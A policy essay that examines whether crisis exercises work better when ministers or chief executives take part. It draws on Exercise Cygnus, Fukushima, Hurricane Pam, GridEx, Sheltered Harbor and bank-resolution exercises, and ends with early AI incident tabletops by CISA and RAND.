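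Two of the four meetings were for officials and two for ministers. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, chaired the first ministerial meeting, and the Minister for the Cabinet Office, Ben Gummer, chaired the second. Two Welsh ministers, Vaughan Gething and Rebecca Evans, also took part, according to a government note in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus*. The note mentions officials from Scotland and Northern Ireland but no ministers. None of these accounts lists the prime minister, Theresa May, as a player.

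Ministers took part in Exercise Cygnus, but only briefly. A briefing for Welsh ministers, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus* (2023), lists the two ministerial meetings as 100 minutes each, so a minister who attended both would have spent three hours and 20 minutes in the three-day exercise.

Triggle (2023), in *Hunt recounts 'traumatic experience' of pandemic simulation*, reports that the scenario required Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed. Many patients would have died, but their nurses could have saved more lives elsewhere. Hunt refused, and afterwards he recommended that clinicians make such decisions instead of politicians. A deputy taking his place could have identified the dilemma but could not have shown how Hunt himself would respond to it.

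The devolved governments complained that the discussion of rationing care had felt rushed, and the organisers' report still listed who would make the decision as a question for further work. Officials later circulated a draft policy.

### What Cygnus exposed and what it left out

The organisers concluded that Britain's command arrangements were sound but that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They drew 22 detailed lessons. Some plans mentioned organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures existed only in the memories of people who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In one practice message to the public during the exercise, players said the country was well prepared and had robust plans.

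Local responders also rightly doubted that care homes could support the patients hospitals planned to discharge. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, according to the National Audit Office, and not all had been tested for the virus.

The scenario also had a large gap, because it began in week seven and nobody had to try to stop the virus from spreading. Hunt told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that testing and quarantine never came up in the exercise. In *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, its chair, Hallett (2024), calls it a fundamental flaw that Cygnus considered only influenza. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch.

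Hunt and Oliver Letwin differ on whether a minister could have spotted the gap. Hunt thinks politicians are badly placed to challenge a scientific consensus and wants experts to challenge one another. Letwin, who was responsible for resilience until a few months before Cygnus, told the inquiry that he should have asked whether the experts were answering the right questions, and that perhaps only an amateur can do that. What ministers did next gives some support to Letwin's view.

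In February 2017 a cabinet sub-committee on threats and hazards discussed pandemics, with May taking part. It agreed that the government should consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Cygnus had left out all of these subjects. Hallett criticises the meeting because nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. That omission was serious, but the sub-committee still considered better questions than those covered in the exercise.

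### How the work stalled

The sub-committee had asked for a board to carry out the work, and officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health jointly chaired it. The board's work plan of April 2017 left out all three subjects. The sub-committee, which might have noticed the omission, never met again.

The rest of the programme started late and slowed down. In August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning staff, Katharine Hammond, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough people to it. The original deadline was early 2018. In April 2018 Hunt and the new Minister for the Cabinet Office, David Lidington, told colleagues that there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. By then Hammond's staff had paused almost everything except preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet between November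 2018 and November 2019.

According to Hallett, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. The completion rate was 36% after 44 months, compared with 64% after just over two years for the American Cyber Storm exercise.

Brexit accounts for only part of the delay, since Hallett points out that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that preparing for a no-deal Brexit had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Hallett accepts that this work also improved the government's understanding of supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. But the extra staff could not replace a plan to expand social care.

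One product of Cygnus that did get used was an emergency bill drafted by officials. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* describes reports that it became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill, which Parliament rushed through in March 2020. A draft law is a convenient corrective action because a few lawyers can finish it without a large budget and it can be stored for years, whereas extra capacity in care homes costs money every year whether or not a pandemic comes.

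The board's existence may also have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who succeeded Hunt in July 2018, told the inquiry he had found the board reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The board stopped meeting for a year four months after he took office. This resembles Clarke's worry about plans that reassure people without preparing them.

Both men who chaired the ministerial meetings had left their posts by the time Covid-19 arrived. Gething was still the Welsh health minister, but Wales did not finish its work either, apparently because its own board was waiting for the UK government to revise the 2011 national influenza strategy.

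Scotland allows a rough comparison by participants' rank. When the pandemic struck, eight of the 22 recommendations were incomplete there, so Scotland had apparently dealt with 14, compared with eight for the UK. Yet the government's note mentions Scotland sending only officials to the exercise. This is weak evidence that ministers were unnecessary, because the two governments had different responsibilities and may have counted differently, and Scotland had held its own influenza exercise, Silver Swan, six months earlier. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a minister's presence mattered most.

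### The exercise that the health secretary never heard about

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials ran an exercise that came closer to Covid-19. Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Its report listed actions on screening at ports, the choice between quarantine and self-isolation, sampling whole communities, and collecting live data for contact tracing.

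Hunt told the inquiry that nobody had briefed him on Alice. The inquiry's barrister said that on 28 September 2016, less than three weeks before Cygnus began, the Department of Health deprioritised the paper on quarantine options. Hallett reports that the next day the department's board acknowledged it would face "significant issues" if it had to track or quarantine thousands of people.

Hunt himself is not sure that this is a strong argument for having a minister in the room. He said that he would not necessarily have asked for anything different if he had read the report, because its recommendations lacked urgency. As he remembered it, the report proposed an instructional video about the importance of having enough protective equipment, when Britain needed to check whether it had enough. He may be excusing himself a little, but the American corrective actions that began with "consider"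 had the same weakness.

He also understood that the department believed it had implemented 11 of Alice's 12 recommendations, and that the exception concerned communications in the health service. If so, the department could claim a 92% completion rate without having finished the quarantine paper, which might have been the most useful product of the exercise. The completion rate gives every lesson equal weight, although these lessons differed greatly in importance.

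When South Korea had a real MERS outbreak in 2015, its laboratories could not test enough people. Hunt attributes the country's good first year against Covid-19 to public criticism of this failure, which pushed the government to fix it. He is not an authority on Korean politics, but the explanation is plausible because Korean ministers had to answer to angry voters. In Britain, almost nobody outside the health bodies knew that the shelved paper existed, so few people could complain about it. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, learned about Alice in the autumn of 2022.

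The association had similar trouble with Cygnus. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, had taken part, and the association obtained the report in 2020 through another body's legal action. PoliticsHome quotes an unnamed former government source as saying that publication would have terrified people. Secrecy may have prevented alarm, but it also kept the report from the people most likely to ask why 14 lessons were unfinished.

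### What the inquiry recommended

Hallett concluded that there should have been "more ministerial involvement in and oversight of the exercises". The evidence is much stronger for oversight than for involvement. Ministers took part in Cygnus, raised the right questions four months later, and then stopped checking. If they had skipped the exercise but met every three months to review the list of lessons, Britain would probably have implemented more of them.

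She recommends a pandemic exercise for the whole country at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years. Ministers, senior officials, local responders and charities should take part, and a "red team" of outside experts should challenge the planning. The red team most directly addresses the fault in Cygnus, because outsiders who see the scenario beforehand can ask why it starts in week seven.

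The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also set deadlines for publication. Each government should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. It should publish an action plan within six months, with specific steps and the body responsible for each. The report on Cygnus is dated nearly nine months after the exercise, and the government did not publish it until 2020.

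The government agreed to publish exercise reports but did not accept the timetable. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) says reports on the largest exercises may take up to 12 months because they need debriefing, evaluation and clearance. It sets no deadline for action plans. Evaluating thousands of players in three months would certainly be difficult, but an action plan does not need a polished report. With a delay of a year, a minister could also change jobs before anyone asks about the findings.

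Exercise Pegasus is the first test of the new system. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, lists the core days as 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. They covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic, and every government department was due to take part. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines this kind of exercise as one that involves ministers and activates COBR. Pegasus also corrects the main fault of Cygnus by starting with the disease's emergence, which gave the players a chance to contain it.

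The report will probably be slow to appear. In January 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that the recovery phase would follow that summer and the report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). A winter report would come more than a year after the containment phase, and would meet the 12-month limit only if the limit is counted from the recovery phase.

HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the government used early findings in a new pandemic strategy, which replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and is backed by about £1 billion for health protection. The organisers of Cygnus had suggested reviewing the old strategy, but the government replaced it only after more than nine years and a real pandemic.

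### Two prime ministers and a reactor without cooling

Japan's exercises, unlike Britain's, included the head of government. The prime minister's 2008 nuclear drill simulated a loss of cooling at unit 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi power station. In October 2010 Prime Minister Naoto Kan led a similar drill for the Hamaoka plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors, including unit 3, melted down.

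This case is a favourable test of the claim that a principal's participation is enough, because Kan was still in office, the drill was recent, and it had begun with the right kind of failure. Under Japanese law the prime minister declares a nuclear emergency, yet Kan did not do so until 19:03, more than two hours after the plant's operator, TEPCO, had notified the government that the legal conditions applied. Part of the delay came from a meeting of party leaders that he attended in between. The next morning he flew to the plant, and investigators later criticised his office for intervening directly in the work there and confusing the chain of command.

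In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament to investigate the Fukushima accident found that the government's drills had not allowed for a severe accident, in which the fuel melts, or for a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. The drills lost substance as they grew larger, and in the commission's view officials ran them largely for show. A drill that starts with a loss of cooling can still teach very little if the engineers always restore cooling in time.

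Officials were supposed to manage the response from a command post near the plant, but the earthquake disrupted its power and communications, and the staff had to leave within days because the building had no filters to keep out radioactive material. A separate government investigation found that the internal affairs ministry had pointed out the missing filters in 2009 and the nuclear regulator had not fixed the problem. Inspectors examining the building had therefore found a weakness that mattered more in 2011 than anything the prime ministers had rehearsed.

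Kan's drill may have helped in ways that are hard to see, such as by teaching him more about his legal powers, and no drill could have restored power to the reactors. But his attendance did not make up for the undemanding scenario.

### Hurricane Pam and the cost of a follow-up meeting

In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise in Louisiana based on a fictional Hurricane Pam, a slow category 3 storm that sent water over the levees of New Orleans. About 300 people took part, mostly emergency managers and planners from local, state and federal agencies. They worked in groups on problems such as search and rescue, shelter and medical care, and wrote sections of a plan as they went. In most exercises, the writing comes afterwards.

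Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana 13 months after the exercise. The plan was still a draft, and the problems officials had not solved included how to move people without cars out of the city before the storm. *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), the report of the Senate committee that investigated, says that FEMA cancelled most of the follow-up sessions planned for the first half of 2005. FEMA said it could not find the money for its own staff to travel to them, which would have cost less than $15,000.

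A governor or the head of FEMA could have found $15,000 in an afternoon, once told that a small travel bill was holding up the plan for a flood in New Orleans. They did not need to play in the exercise to do so, which makes this a weak case for involving principals. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report, also found that officials had not fully acted on the lessons of Pam.

Rescuers did use some of the ideas worked out in the Pam exercise, such as dropping people at collection points on dry ground so that boats could return for others. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, while Pam's scenario had projected more than 60,000 deaths, but Pam can't be credited with the difference, because the projection was only a model and Louisiana had revised its road evacuation plan after Hurricane Ivan caused huge traffic jams in September 2004. As in South Korea, a real emergency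 that went badly seems to have led to change faster than a rehearsal did.

### Hospital staff after the Manchester bombing

The evidence is more encouraging for people below senior level. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, in which 22 people were murdered. Staff who had previously taken part in an exercise tended to report having felt better prepared than staff who had not.

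Unlike the other cases, this study compares people who had taken part in exercises with people who had not, in the same emergency. The comparison is fairly weak, because staff rated their own preparedness and those who volunteer for exercises may be more confident anyway. But the result is consistent with exercises working best for people who rehearse the tasks they will later perform. A nurse who has practised receiving many casualties at once, for example, can use what she learned without waiting for a minister to approve a budget.

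### How these cases can mislead

| Exercise | Most senior players | What happened to the lessons | The real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cygnus, 2016** | Health secretary and Cabinet Office minister | 8 of 22 complete by June 2020 | Emergency law was ready, mass testing was not |
| **Alice, 2016** | Health officials | Department shelved the quarantine paper | Britain had no system for mass quarantine |
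| **Japanese drills, 2008 and 2010** | Prime minister | Drills avoided the severe accidents that would have taught most | Slow declaration, confused chain of command |
| **Pam, 2004** | Mostly emergency managers | Plan still in draft | Rescuers used parts of it, evacuation failed many people without cars |
| **Hospital exercises before the Manchester bombing** | Healthcare staff | Staff could apply them directly | Staff who had exercised felt better prepared |

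The table is weak evidence that exercises for senior people fail, because most of these cases are famous for what went wrong. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so an exercise that led to unpublicised fixes, and was followed by an emergency that nobody remembers, has little chance of appearing in the table.

Reading only disaster inquiries can make governments seem much more likely to ignore their exercises than they are. Suppose 100 governments hold an exercise, half of them fix the gaps it reveals, and all of them later face the emergency they rehearsed. Suppose the emergency becomes a disaster for 20% of those that fixed the gaps and 60% of those that did not. There will be 40 disasters, each followed by an inquiry, and 30 of the inquiries will find that the government ignored its lessons. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will believe that governments ignore their exercises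 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. They also cannot tell that fixing the gaps cut the risk by two-thirds, because they never see the 60 governments that coped.

Hindsight can also make an exercise seem more predictive than it was. Cygnus produced 22 lessons, and almost any pandemic would have closely matched some of them. Choosing which exercise to remember has a similar effect. Hallett's timeline of key British exercises between 2003 and 2018 has 13 entries, five of them about SARS or MERS, both caused by coronaviruses. Critics could say that Britain prepared for the wrong disease or that it rehearsed the right one five times, depending on which exercises they choose. Neither claim is quite fair, since none of the 13 tested a new disease spreading on the scale of a pandemic.

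Because of how these cases were selected, they cannot be used to estimate how often exercises with principals succeed. Cygnus and the Japanese drills still show that a principal's participation is not sufficient, since a counterexample is valid however it was found. The cases barely test whether principals are necessary, because inquiries into disasters are unlikely to identify exercises that produced binding commitments without principals.

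A fairer study would choose the exercises before looking at what followed them. A researcher could take all 13 on Hallett's timeline, record the most senior player in each, and count how many of its lessons had an owner, a deadline and funding a year later. The sample would be small, but it would include exercises that nobody has had a reason to investigate.

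## Executive exercises in banking and electricity

Public inquiries mostly examine exercises that failed, while industry bodies like to publicise those that led to changes. The strongest evidence for inviting principals comes from electricity and banking, where lasting arrangements have followed exercises involving chief executives or heads of agencies. Documents confirm that some of these arrangements resulted from the exercises, but for others the evidence comes only from the accounts of people with a stake in the exercise.

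### Lending experts after a cyberattack

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, runs an exercise called GridEx every two years. Thousands of utility staff and officials respond to a simulated attack from their own workplaces, and a much smaller group of leaders discusses the policy questions in an executive tabletop.

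The third GridEx, in November 2015, simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. According to NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016), 32 people took part in the six-hour executive tabletop, and about 70 of their associates watched. The industry sent chief executives of utilities and grid operators. The government sent "senior officials", including some from the White House, the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the FBI. NERC does not give the officials' titles, so the government may have sent only deputies rather than principals.

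The discussion exposed a gap in how utilities help one another. After a big storm, they lend each other repair crews under mutual assistance agreements. But after a cyberattack, repairs might not start until somebody understood the attack. NERC noted that the industry had only a limited ability to analyse malware and would probably need experts from software suppliers, equipment vendors or the government.

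Daily Energy Insider, a trade publication, reports that executives at the exercise saw the need for a programme to fill this gap, and that the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) launched one within a year. Chief executives lead this council, which coordinates the industry's security work with the federal government. Its Cyber Mutual Assistance programme lets utilities ask one another for help after a cyberattack. More than 130 organisations soon joined. By the fifth GridEx, in 2019, the programme covered about 80% of American electricity customers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. The council's response was fast by the standards of the federal government's Top Officials exercises.

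The programme may have had a cause besides GridEx III. Hackers attacked Ukraine's electricity companies in December 2015, a month after the exercise, and an industry presentation by Batz lists both events as preceding the programme. The exercise probably supplied the idea. Before the end of 2015, E&E News' *Next for the grid — a national disaster recovery plan* reported that participants saw a mutual assistance plan as an obvious goal, and utilities had long had such plans for storms. The attack may then have made it much easier to persuade companies to join.

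The claim that the executives themselves spotted the need comes mostly from the industry. EEI, the association of investor-owned utilities, makes it on its website, and ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, also says the idea came from an earlier GridEx. NERC's report describes the shortage of malware experts but does not recommend a programme for sharing them.

This omission slightly strengthens the case for attending. A chief executive who missed the exercise and read the report four months later would have learned about the problem but not the solution. He might still have heard about the solution from one of the 70 observers.

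Cyber Mutual Assistance is only partly a binding commitment. According to the American Public Power Association, each member names a coordinator and signs a non-disclosure agreement, but publicly owned utilities can join for free and members choose when and how they help, so no utility can be forced to send its experts.

That freedom matters more in a cyberattack than in a storm. A utility in Ohio can lend crews to Florida during a hurricane because it knows the storm isn't heading for Ohio. Cyberattacks, as Batz points out in the slides, usually come without notice and have no geographical boundary, so every utility will wonder whether it is next. Utilities tested the programme during the 2019 exercise. That test could show whether members know how to ask for help, but not whether they would give it when they felt threatened.

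### What happened to GridEx's other lessons

The executives in 2015 discussed several harder subjects: how to run the grid in a simpler way if its normal systems failed, how to keep utilities from defaulting on their debts during a long outage, and what to do about legal requirements that could delay repairs. NERC recorded these as matters to consider, without naming an owner or a deadline. Work did begin on simpler ways of running the grid, which the ESCC (2017) describes as a focus after GridEx III and the Ukrainian attack.

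Progress on emergency powers seems to have been slower. Chief executives and federal officials had been holding these tabletops since at least 2013. Daily Energy Insider reported that the recommendations after the fourth GridEx, in 2017, included developing the council's processes for emergency orders, which is close to the question of who orders the power cuts in the ice storm. The recommendations also included continuing to promote Cyber Mutual Assistance, the industry's main success.

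NERC did better with lessons that it could apply by itself than with those that depended on the utilities. After players in the second GridEx asked for more time to respond, for instance, it ran most of the third in real time. But only about 24% of the utilities that actively took part sent NERC a report on what they had learned, even though it had promised not to attribute the lessons to individual companies or take enforcement action related to participation. Many utilities may still have been reluctant to describe their weaknesses to the body that enforces their standards.

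In 2024, after four more exercises, ASIS International was still citing the cyber assistance idea as an example of GridEx's benefits. This may mean that later exercises achieved less, or only that the idea is easy to explain.

### Backup copies of bank accounts

American banks have a similar success story. If a cyberattack destroyed a bank's records, there might be no way to know how much money each customer had. Under Sheltered Harbor, a not-for-profit scheme, each member bank copies its most important account data to an offline vault every night and plans how customers would get at least some of their money while it repairs its systems. ThinkAdvisor (2018) describes a "buddy system", in which paired banks promise to step in for each other using the backup.

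Sheltered Harbor's president traces the scheme to exercises that the industry and the government held jointly in 2015 (Recalde, in *The Best Defense is a Plan C*). He has an interest in a neat founding story, but press reports support him. According to Data Center Knowledge, banks formed Sheltered Harbor after taking part in one of the "Hamilton Series" of exercises. The US Treasury ran the series with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which banks warn each other about threats. The exercise showed that a data breach at even a small local bank could damage confidence in the whole financial system.

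As in the power industry, a real attack, rather than the exercises, could explain the idea. ThinkAdvisor dates it to 2014, when hackers deleted large amounts of data at Sony's film studio and bankers who were already holding regular exercises realised the same could happen to them. The exercises may have turned a general worry into a specific plan, but the bankers might have made such a plan without them.

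FS-ISAC announced the scheme in November 2016 (ABA Banking Journal, *FS-ISAC Announces New Cyber Resilience Initiative*, 2016). Four months later, the organisations behind it represented roughly 60% of American retail bank and brokerage accounts, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017), but they were still aiming to have most members using the system by the end of the year. Membership is voluntary, but banks that implement the standard can earn a certificate, which lets outsiders check that they have done so. Cyber Mutual Assistance has no obvious equivalent to this certificate.

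Recalde does not give the ranks of the 2015 participants, so his account does not show whether chief executives or the treasury secretary took part. Senior people did lead the project afterwards, with James Rosenthal, a former chief operating officer of Morgan Stanley, and Phil Venables, the chief operational risk officer of Goldman Sachs, as co-chairs. Hundreds of specialists developed the standards. Sheltered Harbor is therefore decent evidence that an exercise can lead to a lasting arrangement if people with influence take up the work, but not that principals have to take part in the exercise.

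### Central bankers rehearse a bank failure

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments' main options for a large failing bank were to let it go into insolvency, which would cause huge disruption, or to rescue it with public money. Many countries have since given an authority the power of "resolution", which means selling the bank or imposing losses on its investors while its services continue. Resolving a global bank takes cooperation between countries, because each may be tempted to keep whatever money the bank holds there.

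The people who would make these decisions rehearse them together in the Trilateral Principal Level Exercise. The SRB (2026), the authority that handles failing banks in the European banking union, lists the participants in the 18 April 2026 exercise as the heads of resolution authorities, regulators, central banks and finance ministries from the United States, Britain and the banking union. American and British officials began the series in 2014, and the Europeans joined in 2016. The 2022 exercise followed six earlier cross-border events for principals (SRB, 2022). Before the principals met in October 2016, the authorities had held a staff-level exercise and spent almost a year planning (SRB's *U.S., European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning*).

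No other exercise described so far has had such consistently senior players or been tested so quickly and publicly. On Friday 10 March 2023, customers withdrew £2.9 billion, or 30% of all deposits, from the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank, whose American parent was collapsing. The Bank of England at first planned to put the subsidiary into insolvency, which would have compensated depositors for only 4.6% of total deposits. By 7am on Monday it had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, and customers kept full access to their money. Cull (2026) writes in *Being ready for cross-border resolution* that the Bank coordinated closely with the American authorities at all levels throughout the weekend.

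Officials give the exercises some of the credit. Dave Ramsden, the Bank's deputy governor responsible for resolution, said nine months later that he had little doubt that discussions with other authorities had strengthened the response. He mainly credited crisis management groups, in which the authorities responsible for a global bank plan for its failure, and mentioned the trilateral exercise as a further example. Ruth Smith (2026), another Bank official, calls both the groups and the exercise "essential" in her speech *Testing times require time for testing*. Cull argues that authorities should repeat exercises regularly because staff, markets and laws change.

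These officials know first-hand how the weekend went, but they were praising their own preparations, and much else had changed since 2008. Britain now had a law that let the Bank sell a failing bank without its shareholders' approval. Silicon Valley Bank was also a large regional bank, whereas the exercises are about global banks. That could count in the exercises' favour if meeting to discuss global banks made it easier for principals to work together on a smaller one.

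Credit Suisse nearly collapsed the following weekend. Switzerland is not a party to the trilateral exercises, yet Cull describes equally close cooperation between the Bank of England and the Swiss regulator. The two authorities had a crisis management group, years of contact and about five months' warning, since customers had begun withdrawing large sums in October 2022. The Bank had also learned from a real case in 2021, when it gave legal force in Britain to losses that Ukraine had imposed on a failed bank's lenders. Britain was ready to support a Swiss resolution, but UBS bought Credit Suisse before one was needed.

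The Swiss case suggests that good coordination does not require a trilateral exercise for principals. The case is not decisive, because Britain may have held other exercises with the Swiss, and nobody put the plan into effect.

One formal agreement did follow an early exercise. In December 2017, 14 months after the principals met, the European authority and its American counterpart, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), signed an arrangement to plan and conduct cross-border resolutions together (Reg Report (2017)). The two agencies worked together continuously, so I would not credit the exercise with the agreement based on the timing alone.

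### Known problems that stayed open

At least one serious obstacle remained after all these exercises. If the Swiss had resolved Credit Suisse, they would have forced losses on its bondholders, some of them American, by converting or writing down their bonds. In March 2023, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, noted that this would have run into legal challenges.

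Principals had by then met for at least seven cross-border events over nine years, and either nobody had raised the problem or nobody had solved it. It remained unsolved in October 2025, when the FDIC's acting chairman described it in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025). He said the SEC had made little material progress under the previous administration but was now working on it, and that the FDIC would lead an international task force. The FDIC could not settle the matter itself because only the SEC has authority over securities law. Even the heads of a dozen agencies can leave an exercise without the one decision they need, just as the governor and the utility chief could not waive the regulator's 30-day rule.

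Another known gap in Switzerland was the lack of a public liquidity backstop, an arrangement for the state to support emergency lending to a bank in resolution. International regulators recommended in 2016 that countries set one up, and the Swiss regulator and central bank both wanted one by 2018 at the latest. But the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, did not agree on the main features until spring 2022, and parliament was still considering the bill at the end of 2024, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024).

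The committee's explanation is mainly political. After 2015, politicians wanted to keep the large Swiss banks competitive and resisted stricter rules, and the government made concessions to the banks despite warnings from its own experts. Although this was not a failure to follow up an exercise, it shows the resistance an exercise would have had to overcome. Ministers who have already heard a warning and decided not to act on it may not change their minds after a short tabletop exercise. The argument for including them is that an exercise might make the danger vivid enough to persuade them.

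British authorities reportedly had a similar experience before the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, when crisis exercises exposed gaps that nobody fixed. Without knowing the players' ranks and the reasons for the delay, we can't use this case to judge whether senior attendance is sufficient. It would be strong evidence that attendance is not sufficient if the chancellor and the governor of the Bank of England had taken part, but it could support the opposite view if they had sent deputies.

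The consequences of being unprepared are clearer. Cull writes that in 2007 and 2008 most authorities had neither the powers nor the relationships to handle failing banks in an orderly way, and that Britain spent £137 billion on bailouts. Parliament created the current resolution regime in 2009, after the crisis had shown that it was needed.

### Did attendance make the difference?

The successful exercises in electricity and banking had more in common than the seniority of their players. Comparing them with the less successful Top Officials exercises helps identify what else they shared.

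| | Cyber Mutual Assistance | Sheltered Harbor | Trilateral exercises | Top Officials exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principals played** | Yes, from industry | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| **Repeated exercises** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Existing body to do the work** | Council led by chief executives | FS-ISAC and trade associations | Crisis management groups | Committees with little power over departments |
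| **Someone could compel action** | No | No | Only within each country | No |
| **Participants gained from one another's preparation** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many departments saw little value |
| **What followed** | Voluntary programme | Voluntary standard with certificates | Good coordination in 2023, cause uncertain | Few completed actions |

Repetition can't explain the difference, because all four series repeated their exercises. Senior attendance explains it poorly, because the Top Officials exercises had at least some senior players and achieved little, and nobody has shown that Sheltered Harbor's founders got the idea from an exercise for chief executives. Compulsion doesn't explain it either, because both industry schemes are voluntary.

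Having an existing body to act on ideas and a shared interest in cooperating fits the results better. The power industry's council already had a routine for handling problems. Batz's slides describe how it identifies an issue, convenes experts, develops a plan, carries it out and reports back. An idea from GridEx could go straight into that routine. The participants also had a selfish reason to help one another. A run on one bank can spread to its rivals, and a utility that shares experts with others doesn't have to employ enough of its own to handle the worst possible attack. Many departments saw no such benefit in the Top Officials exercises.

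This is only a plausible reading, because four cases can't separate the effects of five conditions that could combine in 32 ways. The conditions also overlap. The council is powerful because chief executives lead it, so it is itself a form of senior involvement, one that doesn't rely on a single exercise. Chief executives who meet regularly could have learned from their staff that there was a shortage of malware experts and started the same programme without the exercise, perhaps a few months later.

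The industry has expanded some mutual aid without crediting an exercise. The council's 2017 list of its initiatives includes schemes for sharing spare transformers, and in its entry on them the council mentions only the need to withstand a range of threats. The executive tabletop is probably worth the six hours if the council usually acts noticeably faster on problems raised there than on problems it learns about in other ways. Otherwise, the exercise adds little.

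Compulsion may matter more for expensive fixes that mainly protect other people. Joining Cyber Mutual Assistance costs little, so volunteers were enough. Preparing a bank for its own failure is expensive, and its managers have less reason to volunteer because they may lose their jobs in any resolution. The Bank of England therefore assesses the larger British banks, expects their boards to take responsibility for fixing problems, and can appoint outside experts to review a bank that leaves them unfixed. Smith says that the banks that do better in these assessments have usually run realistic drills involving several levels of seniority. Good management may explain both the drills and the better results, but her observation doesn't support limiting the exercise to the chief executive.

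## Exercises on AI crises held so far

Exercises on AI crises are newer than those in banking and electricity, and the players in most of the public ones have been specialists or stand-ins. The US government has held exercises with labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, but mainly to practice sharing information about cyberattacks. RAND has run a much larger series on the decisions a president or cabinet would face, usually without the people who hold those jobs. Lab executives reportedly hold exercises too, but mostly to prepare for the politics that would follow a catastrophe.

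### Two exercises and a playbook

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, according to its press release. More than 50 experts, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes the scenario as a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, which is a different problem from a lab losing control of its own model.

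Clayton Romans, who helped run the exercise for CISA, told Axios that the agency learned whom to contact at each company when something goes wrong, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This result is modest but useful, since the utility chief in the ice storm would have saved hours by knowing whom to call.

A second exercise tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). Testing a draft is a good idea because it is still easy to change. CISA (2025) released the finished playbook on 14 January, two weeks after the end-of-year target that Axios had reported. By comparison, the homeland security department's report on its 2007 exercise waited at least a year for approval.

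The playbook comes close to a binding commitment by CISA, since it had an owner, a target date and staff to write it. CISA credits about 150 players across the two exercises, and they seem to have been mostly specialists. This is only mild evidence that an agency can finish work within its own control without principals taking part, because CISA was already planning the playbook at the time of the first exercise. The exercises probably improved the document, but they didn't cause anyone to commit to it.

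The companies committed to much less, because the playbook's ways of sharing information are voluntary. CISA says they can help "if adopted", and the playbook describes what the agency may do with the information it receives. A lab that discovered the theft of one of its models could tell only its lawyers without breaking any promise to CISA.

CISA's announcements date from the playbook's release, so they can't show whether companies later used it. The best evidence would be a real incident that a company reported by following the playbook. The playbook doesn't seem to have solved the wider problem, because more than a year later RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* still recommended that the government form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. RAND was considering a wider range of emergencies, though, so its recommendation doesn't prove that the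 playbook failed at its narrower task.

### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND calls its method "The Day After". Its researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players (RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*). The current series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in one account as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The scenarios also cover less capable systems.

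Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the procedure:

1. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many sessions each plays a member of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their post but don't imitate any real holder of it.
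2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and public information. They can ask questions.
3. They discuss their aims and the options their staff have prepared, then recommend a response to the president.
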